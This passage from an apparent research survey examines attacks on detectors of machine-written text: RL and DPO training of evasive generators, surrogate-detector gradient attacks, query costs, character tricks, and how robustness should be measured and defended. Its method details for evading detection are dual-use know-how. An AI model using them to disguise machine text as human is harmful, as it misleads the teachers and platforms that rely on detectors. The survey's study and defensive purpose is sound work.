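where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging the objective gives β ln Z − β × KL(π, π*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is largest when the divergence is zero, so the best possible model is π* itself.

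Suppose the reward is 1 for a text that passes and 0 for one that fails, and β is 0.2. Each passing text's probability is multiplied by exp(5), or 148, before the division by Z. If 2% of the original model's texts passed, the new share is

0.02 × 148 / (0.02 × 148 + 0.98) = 0.75

Selection would need 69 independent tries per text to reach the same 75%. The result depends heavily on β, with the share rising only to 13% at β = 0.5 but to 99.8% at β = 0.1.

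The formula also keeps the relative probabilities of the passing texts unchanged, so the ideal attacker favours those that the original model was most likely to generate. A text that the original model could never generate remains impossible. Real training uses a limited number of samples and may end far from this optimum.

### The first clear demonstration

*Language Model Detectors Are Easily Optimized Against* (Nicks, Mitchell and colleagues, 2024) trained Llama-2-7B with this objective to write evasive text from the start. Direct preference optimization (DPO) worked much better than using the detector's scores directly as rewards. For DPO, the model wrote two continuations of the same opening, and training raised the probability of the one the detector scored as more human, relative to the other.

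DPO follows from the formula for π*. Solving it for the reward gives r(y) = β ln(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β ln Z. Subtracting one text's reward from another's cancels the unknown Z, so the difference depends only on probabilities that the attacker can compute. The training loss is lower when the model ranks each pair of texts in the same order as the detector.

With this method, the AUROC of OpenAI's detector fell from 0.84 to 0.63, while the model's perplexity on human web text rose only from 8.7 to 9.0. A weaker penalty lowered the AUROC to 0.28, at a perplexity of 11.7. A useful attack needed fewer than 10,000 queries, and Nicks and colleagues put the cost at under $150 for the commercial detectors in their study.

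Their results on those detectors, as they stood in 2023, are uneven. Originality.ai, the only one that was highly accurate before the attack, fell from an AUROC of 0.99 to 0.62. Sapling's hardly moved, from 0.75 to 0.74. Winston AI started near chance and fell from 0.53 to 0.20. GPTZero also started near chance, at 0.57, but the paper gives both 0.57 and 0.16 for what appears to be the same model. The generator was a base model, whose output lacks a chatbot's style, and its passages were only about 120 tokens long.

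A test with creative writing is more convincing. Nicks and colleagues trained a small chat model for two hours against Originality.ai. Before training, the detector caught 89% of the model's stories at a false-positive rate of 1%. It caught 32% after one round of training and 23% after a second.

The attack also carried over to a new task. A chat model was trained on general instructions, using texts that ChatGPT had written and OpenAI's detector had ranked. When the model then wrote essays, the detector's AUROC on them was 0.43, down from 0.83. Training on essays lowered it to 0.26.

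If the penalty is too weak, the model can evade the detector but write incoherent text. One model trained against GPTZero with a very small β lowered the AUROC to 0.06, but one of its abstracts opened with neuroimaging evidence and then discussed two lost British battalions at Singapore.

### StealthRL: training against two detectors

Ranganath and Ramesh trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to paraphrase text written by other models, using GRPO with 10,000 texts and a group size of eight. The reward combined OpenAI's detector (weight 0.6), Fast-DetectGPT (0.4) and a term for similarity in meaning (0.1). Training did not use Binoculars or MAGE, so these can be used to test whether the attack works on unfamiliar detectors.

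After training, the model wrote one paraphrase per text without querying any detector. The table gives detection rates on 14,656 machine texts, with each threshold set to flag 1% of 15,310 human texts.

| Detector | Used in training | Unaltered | Ordinary paraphrase | StealthRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's detector | Yes | 20.3% | 11.1% | 0.2% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | Yes | 38.8% | 14.8% | 0.2% |
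| Binoculars | No | 36.7% | 15.8% | 0.2% |
| MAGE | No | 84.3% | 72.0% | 8.9% |

The average detection rate fell from 45.0% to 2.4%. Ranganath and Ramesh report this as a 97.6% success rate, but the detectors already missed 55% of the texts without an attack.

Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT are both likelihood-based detectors, so the attack unsurprisingly works on both. MAGE is a stricter test. Its AUROC was still 0.891 after the attack, so it still ranked most machine texts above most human ones, but it caught 27.2% of the attacked texts when the threshold allowed 5% false positives.

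StealthRL reduced Binoculars' AUROC to 0.055, so the detector nearly always scored the attacked texts as more human than real human writing. This is probably because StealthRL makes text hard to predict. It raised average perplexity from 27 to 149, well above the level needed for a detector of this kind to score text as human. An operator who knew of the attack could look for extreme scores at the human end of the scale.

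The texts also lost much of their meaning. An automatic test of whether the original and the rewrite imply each other gave a score of 0.32 out of 1, compared with 0.97 for ordinary paraphrases. It is unclear whether evasion required this. On a smaller set of texts used to choose the final settings, those settings gave an average perplexity of 32 and much better quality ratings, and three detectors still caught only 5.0% of the texts.

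### DEPO: a limit on lost meaning

A fixed weight on similarity gives the attacker little control, because the attacker can't know in advance how much meaning a given weight will preserve. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026) instead set a minimum similarity in *Detector-Evasive LLM Paraphrasing via Constrained Policy Optimization*. Their attack, DEPO, maximises evasion while requiring an average BERTScore of at least 0.85. BERTScore compares two texts by matching their token vectors, and identical texts score 1.

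DEPO also uses groups of rewrites, but it computes one relative score for evasion and another for similarity, then adds them with a weight λ on similarity. After each step it adjusts the weight:

new λ = max(0, λ − η × (average similarity − 0.85))

Here η is a small step size. If the rewrites have drifted too far, λ rises and similarity counts for more in the next step. If they are closer than necessary, λ falls and evasion counts for more.

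The next table shows how many machine texts passed the MAGE detector, which DEPO used for training. It gives results at a threshold of 0.5 and at the much higher threshold that flags 1% of human texts.

| Attack | BERTScore | Passed at 0.5 | Passed at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.7% | 7.8% |
| Ordinary paraphrase | 0.854 | 3.0% | 27.6% |
| StealthRL | 0.613 | 2.1% | 78.9% |
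| Training on evasion only | 0.798 | 89.5% | 99.5% |
| DEPO | 0.857 | 72.5% | 95.7% |

DEPO's paraphrases were about as close to the originals as ordinary paraphrases, but far more of them evaded the detector. Fixed weights were hard to tune. Raising the weight on similarity from 0.3 to 0.5 cut the evasion rate at the lower threshold from 77% to 35%, while BERTScore rose only from 0.834 to 0.837.

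Whether the attack works depends largely on the minimum. On a smaller test set, the average evasion reward was 0.87 with a minimum of 0.80, 0.71 with a minimum of 0.85, and 0.02 with a minimum of 0.90. So a detector that is easy to evade with free paraphrasing may be hard to evade with light editing. The minimum also applies only to the average, so individual texts can lose more meaning than the minimum would imply.

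Both 2026 papers report beating "adversarial paraphrasing", but they tested a version that picks the best of four complete paraphrases. Cheng and colleagues search much more thoroughly, using the detector to choose every token, so these comparisons do not show that reinforcement learning works better than their method.

### SHADE: evasion through simpler language

StealthRL evaded its detectors with less predictable text, while Tommasel and Rodriguez's system, SHADE, ended up with simpler text. They entered SHADE in the ELOQUENT competition, which tests generated texts against detectors that the entrants have not seen. They used GRPO to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against their own copy of a detector that had done well the year before. The copy used a smaller language model and had an F1 score of 99% on validation texts (F1 combines the detection rate with the share of flagged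 texts that are machine-written).

Before training, 1.5% of the model's texts passed this detector. After training, 59.1% passed on the first try and 98.5% within ten tries. The average text shrank from 551 words to 374, and a standard readability score rose from 41.9 to 52.7 (higher is easier). Vocabulary became less varied, with the ratio of different words to total words falling from 0.48 to 0.41. The shorter length cannot explain this fall, because shorter texts have fewer chances to repeat a word and so normally have a higher ratio. Pairs of neighbouring words also recurred more often.

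Evading the detector didn't make SHADE's writing especially human, because the reward measured only the detector's score, and short, plain prose happened to score low. Without a penalty for drifting from the original model, the fully trained model kept repeating the same tokens. In the competition, two versions of SHADE came sixth and seventh, in the middle of the ranking, so near-perfect evasion of one detector gave only a moderate advantage against others.

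### Using another detector's gradient

An attacker can compute a gradient on a surrogate detector. The attacker usually takes an open language model that resembles what is known of the target and fine-tunes it on similar texts, labelled by the target if possible. HMGC, GREATER and GradEscape can then run on the surrogate as if it were the real detector.

An attack that uses a surrogate detector's gradient works better the more closely the surrogate matches the target. HMGC reduced detection by 97% with the target's own gradient, but by 46% with a surrogate's. GREATER always takes its gradient from a surrogate. It evaded its target on 97% of texts when it could also test its changes against the target's verdicts, and on 69% when Li and colleagues limited it to the surrogate.

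That is still better than most attacks that never query the target. In the same test, replacing words with dictionary synonyms worked on 43% of texts, and HMGC worked on only 30%. A gradient-guided search using an imperfect surrogate can evidently do worse than plain synonym replacement, although these attacks did not all change the same amount of text.

Li and colleagues also report that the choice of surrogate hardly matters. Two models, each trained on either of two collections, gave success rates between 95.7% and 96.6%. But in those tests GREATER could query the target, and the target's outputs can be used to correct a surrogate's mistakes. The results are therefore weak evidence about an attacker who can't query the target.

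Meng and colleagues made the surrogate a closer copy of the target. They submitted 2,000 texts to the target, a sixth of the number used to train it, and recorded only the label it gave each one. They then trained the surrogate to reproduce those labels. GradEscape's rewriter, trained through this copy, was about 90% as effective as one trained through the target. On ChatGPT's answers, the results varied more when the surrogate had fewer labels, possibly because it had overfitted to them. An attacker with 12,000 labelled texts of the same kind as the target's training data could come close to the white-box result without querying the target.

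The team then attacked two commercial services, Sapling and Scribbr, using the two collections on which each service had been most accurate. The table shows the share of machine texts that passed at a threshold of 0.5.

| Service | Texts | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sapling | ChatGPT's answers | 0.0% | 44.8% |
| Sapling | Wikipedia introductions | 2.6% | 57.8% |
| Scribbr | ChatGPT's answers | 1.8% | 78.5% |
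| Scribbr | Research abstracts | 0.8% | 65.8% |

Meng and colleagues could not determine what kind of model Scribbr used, yet the attack worked better on Scribbr than on Sapling. The surrogate therefore does not need the same design as the target. Scribbr has since moved to stronger detectors, so the results for Scribbr apply to an older version of the service. The machine-generated texts also came from older models, GPT-3 and early versions of ChatGPT.

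### Why attacks transfer, and when they do not

Szegedy and colleagues had already found that images altered to fool one network often fool another. Cheng and colleagues offer an explanation for why this also happens with text detectors. They argue that good detectors must avoid flagging human writing, so they all come to represent it in a similar way, and a text that one detector classifies as human will be classified as human by the rest.

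Their own results only partly fit this explanation. The best guide on average was OpenAI's 2019 detector, which caught just 16% of the unaltered texts. If transfer came from an accurate picture of human writing, a better detector should have been a better guide. Part of the effect has a simpler explanation. Using any detector to steer the paraphraser away from its most probable words is enough to mislead detectors that measure predictability. Ordinary paraphrases had an average perplexity of 9.3, compared with 14.3 for guided ones and 15.0 for human texts.

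Shared cues also explain why attacks spread most easily among similar detectors. Nicks and colleagues found that training against the larger version of OpenAI's detector lowered the smaller version's AUROC from 0.78 to 0.55. The AUROC of Originality.ai, which uses a similar model, fell from 0.99 to 0.69, while DetectGPT's stayed at 0.81. Training against plain log-probability lowered that measure's AUROC to 0.32 but made OpenAI's detector slightly more accurate.

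In these results, attacks trained against the most easily defeated detectors tended to transfer least to other detectors. An attacker can defeat a detector that has a peculiar weakness by exploiting that weakness, which other detectors don't share. SHADE's result in the competition fits this account. DetectGPT was an exception. Training against it lowered its own AUROC from 0.81 to 0.47 and also weakened the other open detectors that measure predictability, although OpenAI's two detectors became slightly more accurate.

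Detectors trained on the same texts also seem to share many weaknesses, even when they are built on different language models. Meng and colleagues averaged the scores of three such detectors, but this only halved GradEscape's evasion rate on ChatGPT's answers.

Training the target detector and the surrogate on different data can make an attack look more transferable than it is. GradEscape usually evaded the target more often when the two were trained on different datasets. Meng and colleagues attribute this to the target being less accurate on unfamiliar texts, even without an attack.

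Ordinary paraphrasing can also produce evasion that looks like transfer, as the results for DEPO show. The figures are the shares of machine texts that passed detectors DEPO had not trained against. The detectors' thresholds were not set to a common false-positive rate.

| Detector | Unaltered | Ordinary paraphrase | DEPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's detector | 32% | 47% | 58% |
| RADAR | 28% | 26% | 36% |
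| Binoculars | 47% | 74% | 92% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 53% | 74% | 91% |

For every detector except RADAR, paraphrasing without any feedback produced more than half of the increase. Wang and colleagues then trained a second version on a different collection, RAID, with RADAR as the detector. On RAID texts, it evaded RADAR 95% of the time, compared with 65% for the version trained against MAGE, but it evaded MAGE only 19% of the time, compared with 86% for the MAGE-trained version.

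A detector trained for one kind of writing may also resist attacks better than a general-purpose one. Wang and colleagues trained one on reviews of papers submitted to a machine-learning conference in 2017–2019 and tested it on later reviews. DEPO's rewrites reduced its AUROC less than that of the general-purpose detectors, although more of the rewrites still passed.

The evidence on current commercial detectors is thinner. StealthRL and DEPO were tested only on public detectors, and Nicks and colleagues and Meng and colleagues attacked products that have since changed. In Visokay and colleagues' figures, Pangram 4 was much more likely to miss a machine-generated text if the company's smaller open model had also missed it, which shows that related detectors can share errors. These errors did not result from an attack, but a text altered to fool one detector would probably have a better chance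 of fooling a related one.

Dhingra and Pruthi's attack on Pangram 4 changed the kind of model that wrote the text, so it did not need a copy of the detector. Against a strong commercial detector, finding a style missing from its training data may be more promising than approximating its gradient.

### What hiding the gradient costs an attacker

An attack's cost depends mainly on how many scores or verdicts the attacker needs. Meng and colleagues paid half a cent per query. At that price, using a commercial detector to choose every token of a 300-token text would cost up to $75. StealthRL's training, with eight rewrites of each of 10,000 texts in each of three rounds, would take 240,000 queries per detector and cost about $1,200. This is why attackers run the query-heavy part of an attack on detectors they own. Copying the target with 2,000 verdicts would cost about $10 in queries, and the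 attacker can then query the copy without limit.

For a few texts, a direct search takes even fewer queries. GREATER uses about 63 queries per text, so GradEscape, which uses 2,000 queries to copy the detector, needs fewer in total only after about 32 texts. Neither attack needs scores, so an attacker can use either one against a service that shows only verdicts.

Withholding the verdicts as well makes a bigger difference. The attacker must then rely on transfer, which reduced GREATER's success rate from 97% to 69%, and cannot tell which texts will fail. A 31% failure rate is tolerable for a spammer with thousands of pages, but it would be a serious risk for a student with one essay.

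## How should an attack's success be measured?

In *NormDetect*, Cui, Meng and Tang (2026) tested the detector Binoculars on machine texts from the RAID benchmark that contained zero-width characters, which take up no space on the screen. Binoculars caught 2.0% of these texts, compared with 75.5% of unedited ones, so the attack had an evasion rate of 98%. In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, Shill and Nandi (2026) tested the same attack on the same detector and benchmark. Binoculars caught 80% of the edited texts, slightly more than the 74% of unedited texts it caught.

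The thresholds probably explain most of the difference. Binoculars' ratio is lower for machine text. Cui and colleagues allowed a false-positive rate of 0.1%, so they flagged only texts with a ratio below about 0.80, while Shill and Nandi allowed 1% and flagged everything below 0.869. In Cui and colleagues' data, the texts with zero-width characters had an average ratio of 0.85, which lies between the two thresholds. Neither evasion rate reflects the results on human texts. At Shill and Nandi's threshold, Binoculars also flagged 62% of human texts that contained the same characters.

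An evasion rate also depends on how well the detector worked before the attack. Suppose a detector catches 40 of 100 machine texts before an attack and ten of the same 40 afterwards. The evasion rate is 90%, but 60 of the texts would have passed without the attack. The detection rate fell by 30 percentage points, or 75% in relative terms, and the attack succeeded on 75% of the texts that the detector had caught. Papers on attacks use all of these measures.

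The limit on how much an attack may change the text matters as much as the threshold. DEPO, for instance, almost stopped working under a stricter similarity limit. But such a limit is useful only if the similarity score reflects changes in meaning.

### What the usual quality measures miss

ROUGE measures shared wording, so it can score a sentence's negation as more similar to the original than a paraphrase. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) compares "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with its negation and with a paraphrase, "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity". The paraphrase shares five words with the original, so its ROUGE score, counting single words, is 0.67. If the negation only adds "not", it keeps all seven of the original's words and scores 0.93.

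Embedding similarity, which compares a sentence encoder's vectors for the two texts, is supposed to solve this problem. People rated the similarity of Cao's paraphrase to the original at 0.96 out of 1, but eight of nine encoders scored the negation as closer to the original than the paraphrase was, and the ninth scored them equally. One of the eight gave the negation 0.94 and the paraphrase 0.82. This example is worse than average, since the encoders scored the paraphrase as closer 77% of the time over all the pairs that people had rated above 0.8. But negated sentences always scored at least 0.6, and *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) describes negation as a continuing problem for text encoders.

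Encoders struggle even more with numbers. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan et al., 2025) tested 13 encoders on 1,000 financial questions, each with two answers that differed only in a number. For "Who owns over 15% of the company?", an encoder had to place the answer with a 20% stake closer to the question than the one with a 5% stake. The encoders averaged 54% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%.

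One of RAID's standard edits replaces numbers in a text. In a recipe printed by Cui and colleagues, it produced "3/0 cup" of barbecue sauce. Shill and Nandi measured an average similarity of 0.997 between texts before and after this edit, compared with 0.994 for switching between American and British spelling, which doesn't change the meaning. About half of the documents had no numbers to change, but excluding them would lower the number edit's average only to about 0.994. The similarity score compares vectors that each represent a whole passage, and one wrong digit hardly changes the vector.

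Perplexity, the usual measure of fluency, is computed without reference to the original text, so an attack can make a text false without worsening its score. *TH-Bench* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares six attacks on 13 detectors and finds that no attack is best on evasion, text quality and computation required together. It treats lower perplexity as better, but Creanga and Dinu measured an average perplexity of 40.0 for human texts and 30.2 for machine texts. An attack that raised perplexity from 30 to 40 would therefore count as harming quality, even though it brought the text to the human average. Perplexity also depends on the language model used to compute it, so values from different papers are rarely comparable.

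Human readers can notice a reversed claim, but they are expensive. For *Triospect* (2026), five annotators edited 250 machine texts at a cost of about $2,000, and another person checked 25 of them for changes in meaning. If 5% of the edited texts contained such a change, a check of 25 would miss all of them 28% of the time. Researchers therefore often ask a chat model to rate the rewrites, which is cheaper, but the ratings can be too lenient. In an example from Cheng and colleagues, the original text says that an internet upgrade is "only available for initial support", and the rewrite says that people can only get it through limited channels. The model gave this rewrite the same rating as an ordinary paraphrase.

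### What rewriting tools do to facts

A more direct test is to list the facts in the original and look for each one in the rewrite. Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026), in *Humanized but Still True?*, did this for 11 commercial "humanizers", services that rewrite machine text so that detectors pass it. A public leaderboard compares these tools monthly on evasion and embedding similarity. They took the leaderboard's October 2026 results and used a program to check numbers, dates, names of people and organisations, and passages in quotation marks.

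Twenty of the 33 source texts contained at least one of these items, and each tool changed or dropped at least one item in 35% to 65% of those texts. These percentages overstate the damage, because most of the changes were to quoted passages, and only six of the 15 quoted passages were statements by named people. The rest included sample lines for asking a manager for a promotion, which a tool can reword without making anything false. When only numbers and names are counted, the tools altered at least one in 11% to 58% of the texts, and ten of the 11 tools did so in at least 20%. The worst tools altered 13 of 56 numbers.

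With about 20 texts per tool, the ranking is unreliable. A rate of 35%, for example, has a 95% confidence interval of 18% to 57%. AI systems, not people, validated the checking program, and one of them judged that 26 of 31 flagged changes were correct. The program also misses some errors. It accepted a rewrite that changed advice to rest for two or three days before an event into advice to take it easy the day before, because it counted "second" in the phrase "a second ride" elsewhere as the number two.

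Tools that evade detectors better may also damage more facts, but the evidence is inconclusive. The correlation between evasion and retained facts was −0.46, with a confidence interval from −0.65 to 0.08, which includes zero. The two tools that evaded detectors least still altered 55% and 45% of the texts.

This kind of damage can be avoided. Wang, Zhu and Chen also ran an open 12-billion-parameter rewriting model on passages from US federal agencies. The model lost at most 2.8% of the numbers and 1.1% of the names, but it reworded at least two thirds of the quotations despite a prompt to leave them unchanged.

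### Applying the same edits to human texts

Most studies edit only the machine texts and compare them with untouched human ones, although people also run their writing through grammar checkers, reformat it and paste it from programs that leave invisible characters behind. *Style as a Confound* (2026) found that editing the academic prose of non-native English writers shifted most detectors' scores, and that heavier editing usually shifted them further. Some likelihood-based detectors flagged over 99% of these human texts even before they were edited.

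Shill and Nandi therefore applied every edit to both human and machine texts. They took 1,440 human and 720 machine texts from each of two benchmarks, RAID and DetectRL. They used RAID's 11 kinds of edit and DetectRL's six, and added zero-width characters as a seventh kind for DetectRL. With nine detectors, this gave 99 detector–edit pairs on RAID and 63 on DetectRL, 162 in total.

They computed AUROC twice for each pair. The usual, one-sided version compares edited machine texts with unedited human texts. In the two-sided version, the human texts are edited too. They also set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of unedited human texts and kept it fixed. Of the human texts not used to set the thresholds, the detectors flagged 1.1% in RAID and 0.9% in DetectRL.

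The edit seemed to improve detection in 39 of the 162 pairs in the one-sided comparison, and 31 of these gains were statistically significant. In the two-sided comparison, no pair had a significant gain and 93 had a significant loss. The next table gives the results for zero-width characters on RAID. Log-rank works like log-likelihood but uses the tokens' ranks, and Lastde measures how the probabilities vary through the text.

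| Detector | AUROC, no edits | AUROC, one-sided | AUROC, two-sided | Edited human texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 98% |
| Log-rank | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 81% |
| Binoculars | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.65 | 62% |
| Lastde | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 10% |
| Fast-DetectGPT (GPT-Neo) | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 2% |
| RADAR | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.57 | 0% |
| RoBERTa | 0.72 | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0% |

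The log-likelihood detector was reacting to the invisible characters, regardless of who had written the text, which made it almost perfect by the one-sided measure. On DetectRL, the log-likelihood and log-rank detectors flagged all 1,440 edited human texts. This is probably because the characters recur so regularly that a language model learns to predict them, which makes the whole text look predictable.

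RADAR's result is misleading in another way. Its one-sided AUROC rose to 0.96, yet it caught none of the edited machine texts at the fixed threshold, because they scored above most human texts but below the few highest-scoring ones that determine the threshold.

A detector that is better on unedited text can do worse on text with zero-width characters. Shill and Nandi replaced Fast-DetectGPT's GPT-Neo model with the pair of Falcon models that its published code uses by default. On RAID, this raised the AUROC on unedited text from 0.83 to 0.85, but the detector went from flagging 2% of human texts with zero-width characters to flagging 99.9%.

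These percentages show what could happen to someone whose writing another person had tampered with, and that a one-sided AUROC can rise when the detector has stopped distinguishing the classes. They are not estimates of how many people would be wrongly accused because of a detector. RAID's edit fills the text with invisible characters, while a person who copies from a web page might pick up a few, and the study does not measure how common such texts are.

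### Paraphrases and synonym swaps

The next table gives Shill and Nandi's results on RAID for edits that change words. DIPPER paraphrased each text once, and synonym swaps replaced a median of 21% of the words. Detection rates are measured at the threshold that flags 1% of unedited human texts, and the AUROCs are one-sided.

| Detector | AUROC, no edits | AUROC, DIPPER | Detection, no edits | Detection, DIPPER | Detection, synonyms |
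|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.854 | 0.935 | 74% | 68% | 30% |
| Fast-DetectGPT (GPT-Neo) | 0.828 | 0.913 | 69% | 59% | 22% |
| Fast-DetectGPT (GPT-2 XL) | 0.763 | 0.907 | 58% | 53% | 23% |
| Fast-DetectGPT (GPT-2) | 0.725 | 0.849 | 38% | 26% | 11% |
| Lastde | 0.840 | 0.814 | 41% | 18% | 9% |
| Log-likelihood | 0.752 | 0.693 | 21% | 6% | 9% |
| Log-rank | 0.771 | 0.708 | 23% | 7% | 9% |
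| RADAR | 0.874 | 0.857 | 24% | 21% | 16% |
| RoBERTa | 0.724 | 0.814 | 23% | 19% | 17% |

DIPPER raised the AUROC of five detectors and lowered the detection rate of all nine. The two measures can move in opposite directions. Suppose, for example, that seven of ten machine texts score above every human text and three score below every human text. The AUROC is 0.7 and the detection rate is 70%. If, after paraphrasing, all ten score above 95% of the human texts but only five score above the detection threshold, the AUROC is at least 0.95 and the detection rate is 50%. Shill and Nandi found that DIPPER makes machine texts' scores more uniform in this way, apparently because it leaves its own traces in everything it rewrites.

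Detection did not always fall. On DetectRL, DIPPER raised the detection rate of five detectors, including Binoculars, from 73% to 78%. Translating the texts into another language and back was far more damaging there, and cut Binoculars' detection rate to 9%. RADAR caught about as many machine-generated texts after translation (43%) as before (41%), but it also flagged 37% of human texts translated the same way.

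The two-sided test is harder to apply to paraphrasing and translation than to invisible characters. When DIPPER rewrites a person's essay, most of the words come from a machine. Binoculars flagged 14% of such texts, and whether these are errors depends on what counts as machine-written. For this reason, Cui and colleagues separate DIPPER from RAID's ten other edits when they check false positives.

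Synonym swaps did the most damage to likelihood-based detectors, because machine text consists largely of probable words and a synonym is usually less probable. The swaps also lowered the scores of human texts, but for Binoculars this drop was less than half as large as for machine text. They kept more of the meaning than DIPPER by the usual measure, embedding similarity (0.92 compared with 0.87), although a high similarity is only weak evidence that the meaning was preserved. The AUROC of the two trained detectors, RADAR and RoBERTa, fell by only 0.008 and 0.028, respectively. Their detection rates, which were already low, fell by about a third and a quarter.

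### Text length and choice of generator

Shill and Nandi cut some of the RAID texts to 50 words. Fast-DetectGPT's detection rate fell from 72% to 32%, while its false-positive rate stayed at 1%. Binoculars' results changed little. RADAR's detection rate rose from 24% to 74%, but it also flagged 61% of the 50-word human texts. A threshold set on full-length documents was no longer valid for short ones.

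The model that wrote the text made an even larger difference. RAID includes text from 11 generators, each run with both random sampling and greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. Binoculars had an AUROC of 1.000 on greedy output from ChatGPT and 0.430 on sampled output from MPT, an older open model. That gap of 0.570 is about three times the 0.181 drop from synonym swaps, the edit that lowered Binoculars' AUROC most. Eight of the nine detectors showed the same pattern.

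This comparison somewhat overstates the effect of the generators, because it sets the difference between the best and worst of 22 configurations against an average loss over all of them. Still, a researcher can make a detector look strong or weak by choosing the generators. The texts date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures for current models would differ.

### Undoing character tricks

Lookalike letters and invisible characters work against detectors because a detector processes character codes, not the shapes a reader sees. A Cyrillic "а" in an English word usually makes the tokenizer split it into rare pieces. In *SilverSpeak*, Creo and Pudasaini (2025) replaced letters in both human and machine texts and tested seven detectors. They measured the correlation between the detectors' verdicts and the true labels, which is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for one that does no better than chance.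 The average correlation fell from 0.64 to −0.01 when they replaced every letter they could.

Binoculars, Fast-DetectGPT and three other detectors classified nearly every text as human, while DetectGPT and Ghostbuster, a classifier that uses token probabilities, flagged nearly every text once enough letters had changed. One detector that flagged almost every text still had an F1 score of 0.67, the score for flagging everything when half of the texts are machine-written. Flagging everything catches all the machine-written texts (recall of 1), but only half of the flagged texts are machine-written (precision of 0.5), so F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.5 / 1.5.

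An operator can undo most of these tricks before scoring. Shill and Nandi deleted zero-width characters, replaced lookalikes using a table of 47 pairs, and applied NFKC, a standard conversion that merges variant forms of the same character. With the thresholds unchanged, all nine detectors recovered completely from zero-width characters, and the log-likelihood detector's false-positive rate on those texts fell from 98% to 1%. On RAID's lookalike letters, detection returned to between 86% and 104% of its original level. Collapsing repeated spaces undid a trick that adds extra spaces.

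The table of lookalikes is essential because NFKC does not convert letters from one alphabet to another. Creanga and Dinu found that NFKC had no effect on an attack that evaded their detector 41% of the time, while a table of lookalikes cut this to 2%. But a table can be too large. Using the full Unicode list, which has 1,861 relevant entries, altered 15% of unedited documents, compared with 3% for the short table, and raised the false-positive rate of four of the nine detectors.

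In Cui and colleagues' tests, cleaning the text before detection raised Binoculars' detection rate from 4.2% to 56.3% on lookalike letters and from 2.0% to 62.0% on zero-width characters, with no new false positives among 7,521 human texts. A published evasion rate for a character trick therefore depends mostly on whether the tester cleaned the text first. Cleaning cannot restore a replaced word, so the detection rate stayed at 14.5% for synonym swaps and 45.9% for paraphrases.

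### Edits made without the detector's feedback

In Shill and Nandi's study, a program swaps synonyms or paraphrases a passage once, and the edits are the same whichever detector is being tested. Several studies have found that detectors still work well after this kind of rewriting. Baidya and colleagues had a small language model lightly rewrite ChatGPT's answers to make them less formulaic. AUROC rose in nine of ten tests, although the researchers report no exceptions. A second, heavier rewrite lowered the detection rate to between 65% and 92% at a threshold of 0.5. Creanga and Dinu's detector still caught 95% of machine texts after a model instructed to sound more human had rewritten them three times, though it also flagged most formal human writing.

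The same attack can raise one detector's AUROC and lower another's. When Wang, Zhu and Chen ran machine-written versions of federal texts through the open rewriting model, Binoculars' AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.65. The AUROC of Jev, a general-purpose model they asked to identify who had written each text, fell from 0.94 to 0.86.

Attacks often succeed more when the attacker uses a detector to choose the edits. RADAR and Fast-DetectGPT caught far fewer of Cheng and colleagues' guided paraphrases than of their ordinary ones. Zheng and colleagues found a similar contrast when they tested Binoculars on essays. Its AUROC was 0.986 before any attack, 0.988 after DIPPER paraphrased the essays, and 0.998 after a chat model rewrote them with instructions to fool a detector. It fell to 0.419 after HMGC, which searches for edits that fool a surrogate detector. But HMGC only lowered RADAR's AUROC from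 0.947 to 0.933, so edits chosen to fool one detector don't necessarily fool others.

A test on unguided edits estimates how often the detector misses them, but an attacker with feedback searches for the edits it misses. Even if a detector catches all 200 paraphrases in a test, it could still miss up to 1.5% of such paraphrases, and a guided search may find one.

Unguided edits are a useful test because they resemble what a student with a free paraphrasing tool would do. To find out whether a detector withstands someone who studies it, a tester has to search for edits that evade that specific detector, with any input cleaning switched on.

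### What a robustness report should state

Shill and Nandi recommend editing the human texts as well as the machine-generated ones, and reporting detection rates at a fixed false-positive rate, separately for each generator, text length and type of detector. The following list is based on their advice and on the evidence about meaning and guided attacks.

- **Threshold:** how the tester chose it, and what share of human texts it flags in a set not used to choose it.
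- **Detection before and after:** both rates at that threshold, with confidence intervals. AUROC can accompany them but not replace them.
- **Edited human texts:** the share that the detector flags after the same edits, at least for edits that leave the wording to the human author.
- **Changes:** the limit on wording and meaning, and the share of texts that pass with their numbers, names, quotations and negations intact. If 90% of rewrites pass and 40% contain a changed fact, and the two are independent, only 54% both pass and remain accurate.
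- **Texts:** their length, genre and language, which models wrote them, and how those models sampled their words.
- **Cleaning:** whether the detector removed invisible characters and replaced lookalikes before scoring.
- **Attacker:** whether the attack used gradients, scores, verdicts or nothing, on which detector, and with how many queries per text.

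## Can detectors be made harder to attack?

A detector's builder can run an attack as easily as an attacker can. In adversarial training, the builder attacks a set of machine-written texts, labels the altered versions "machine", and trains the detector on them.

### The defender's problem

Let θ stand for the detector's weights, and A(x) for all the altered versions of a machine text x that an attacker would accept, such as those with at most 10% of the words changed. The defender looks for the weights that solve this problem:

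minimise over θ: [average of −ln(1 − p(h)) over human texts h] + [average over machine texts x of the maximum of −ln p(x′) over x′ in A(x)]

Finding the maximum is the same as solving the attacker's problem, because −ln p(x′) is largest where the score is lowest. The defender wants weights that give even the most evasive version of each text a high score.

The defender can alternate between two steps. The first keeps the weights fixed and uses the gradient with respect to the embeddings to search for x′, as in an attack. The second keeps x′ fixed and uses the gradient with respect to the weights to raise its score. If one version of the text is clearly the most evasive, a tiny change in the weights doesn't alter which version that is, so the gradient of the maximum is the gradient at x′ (Danskin's theorem).

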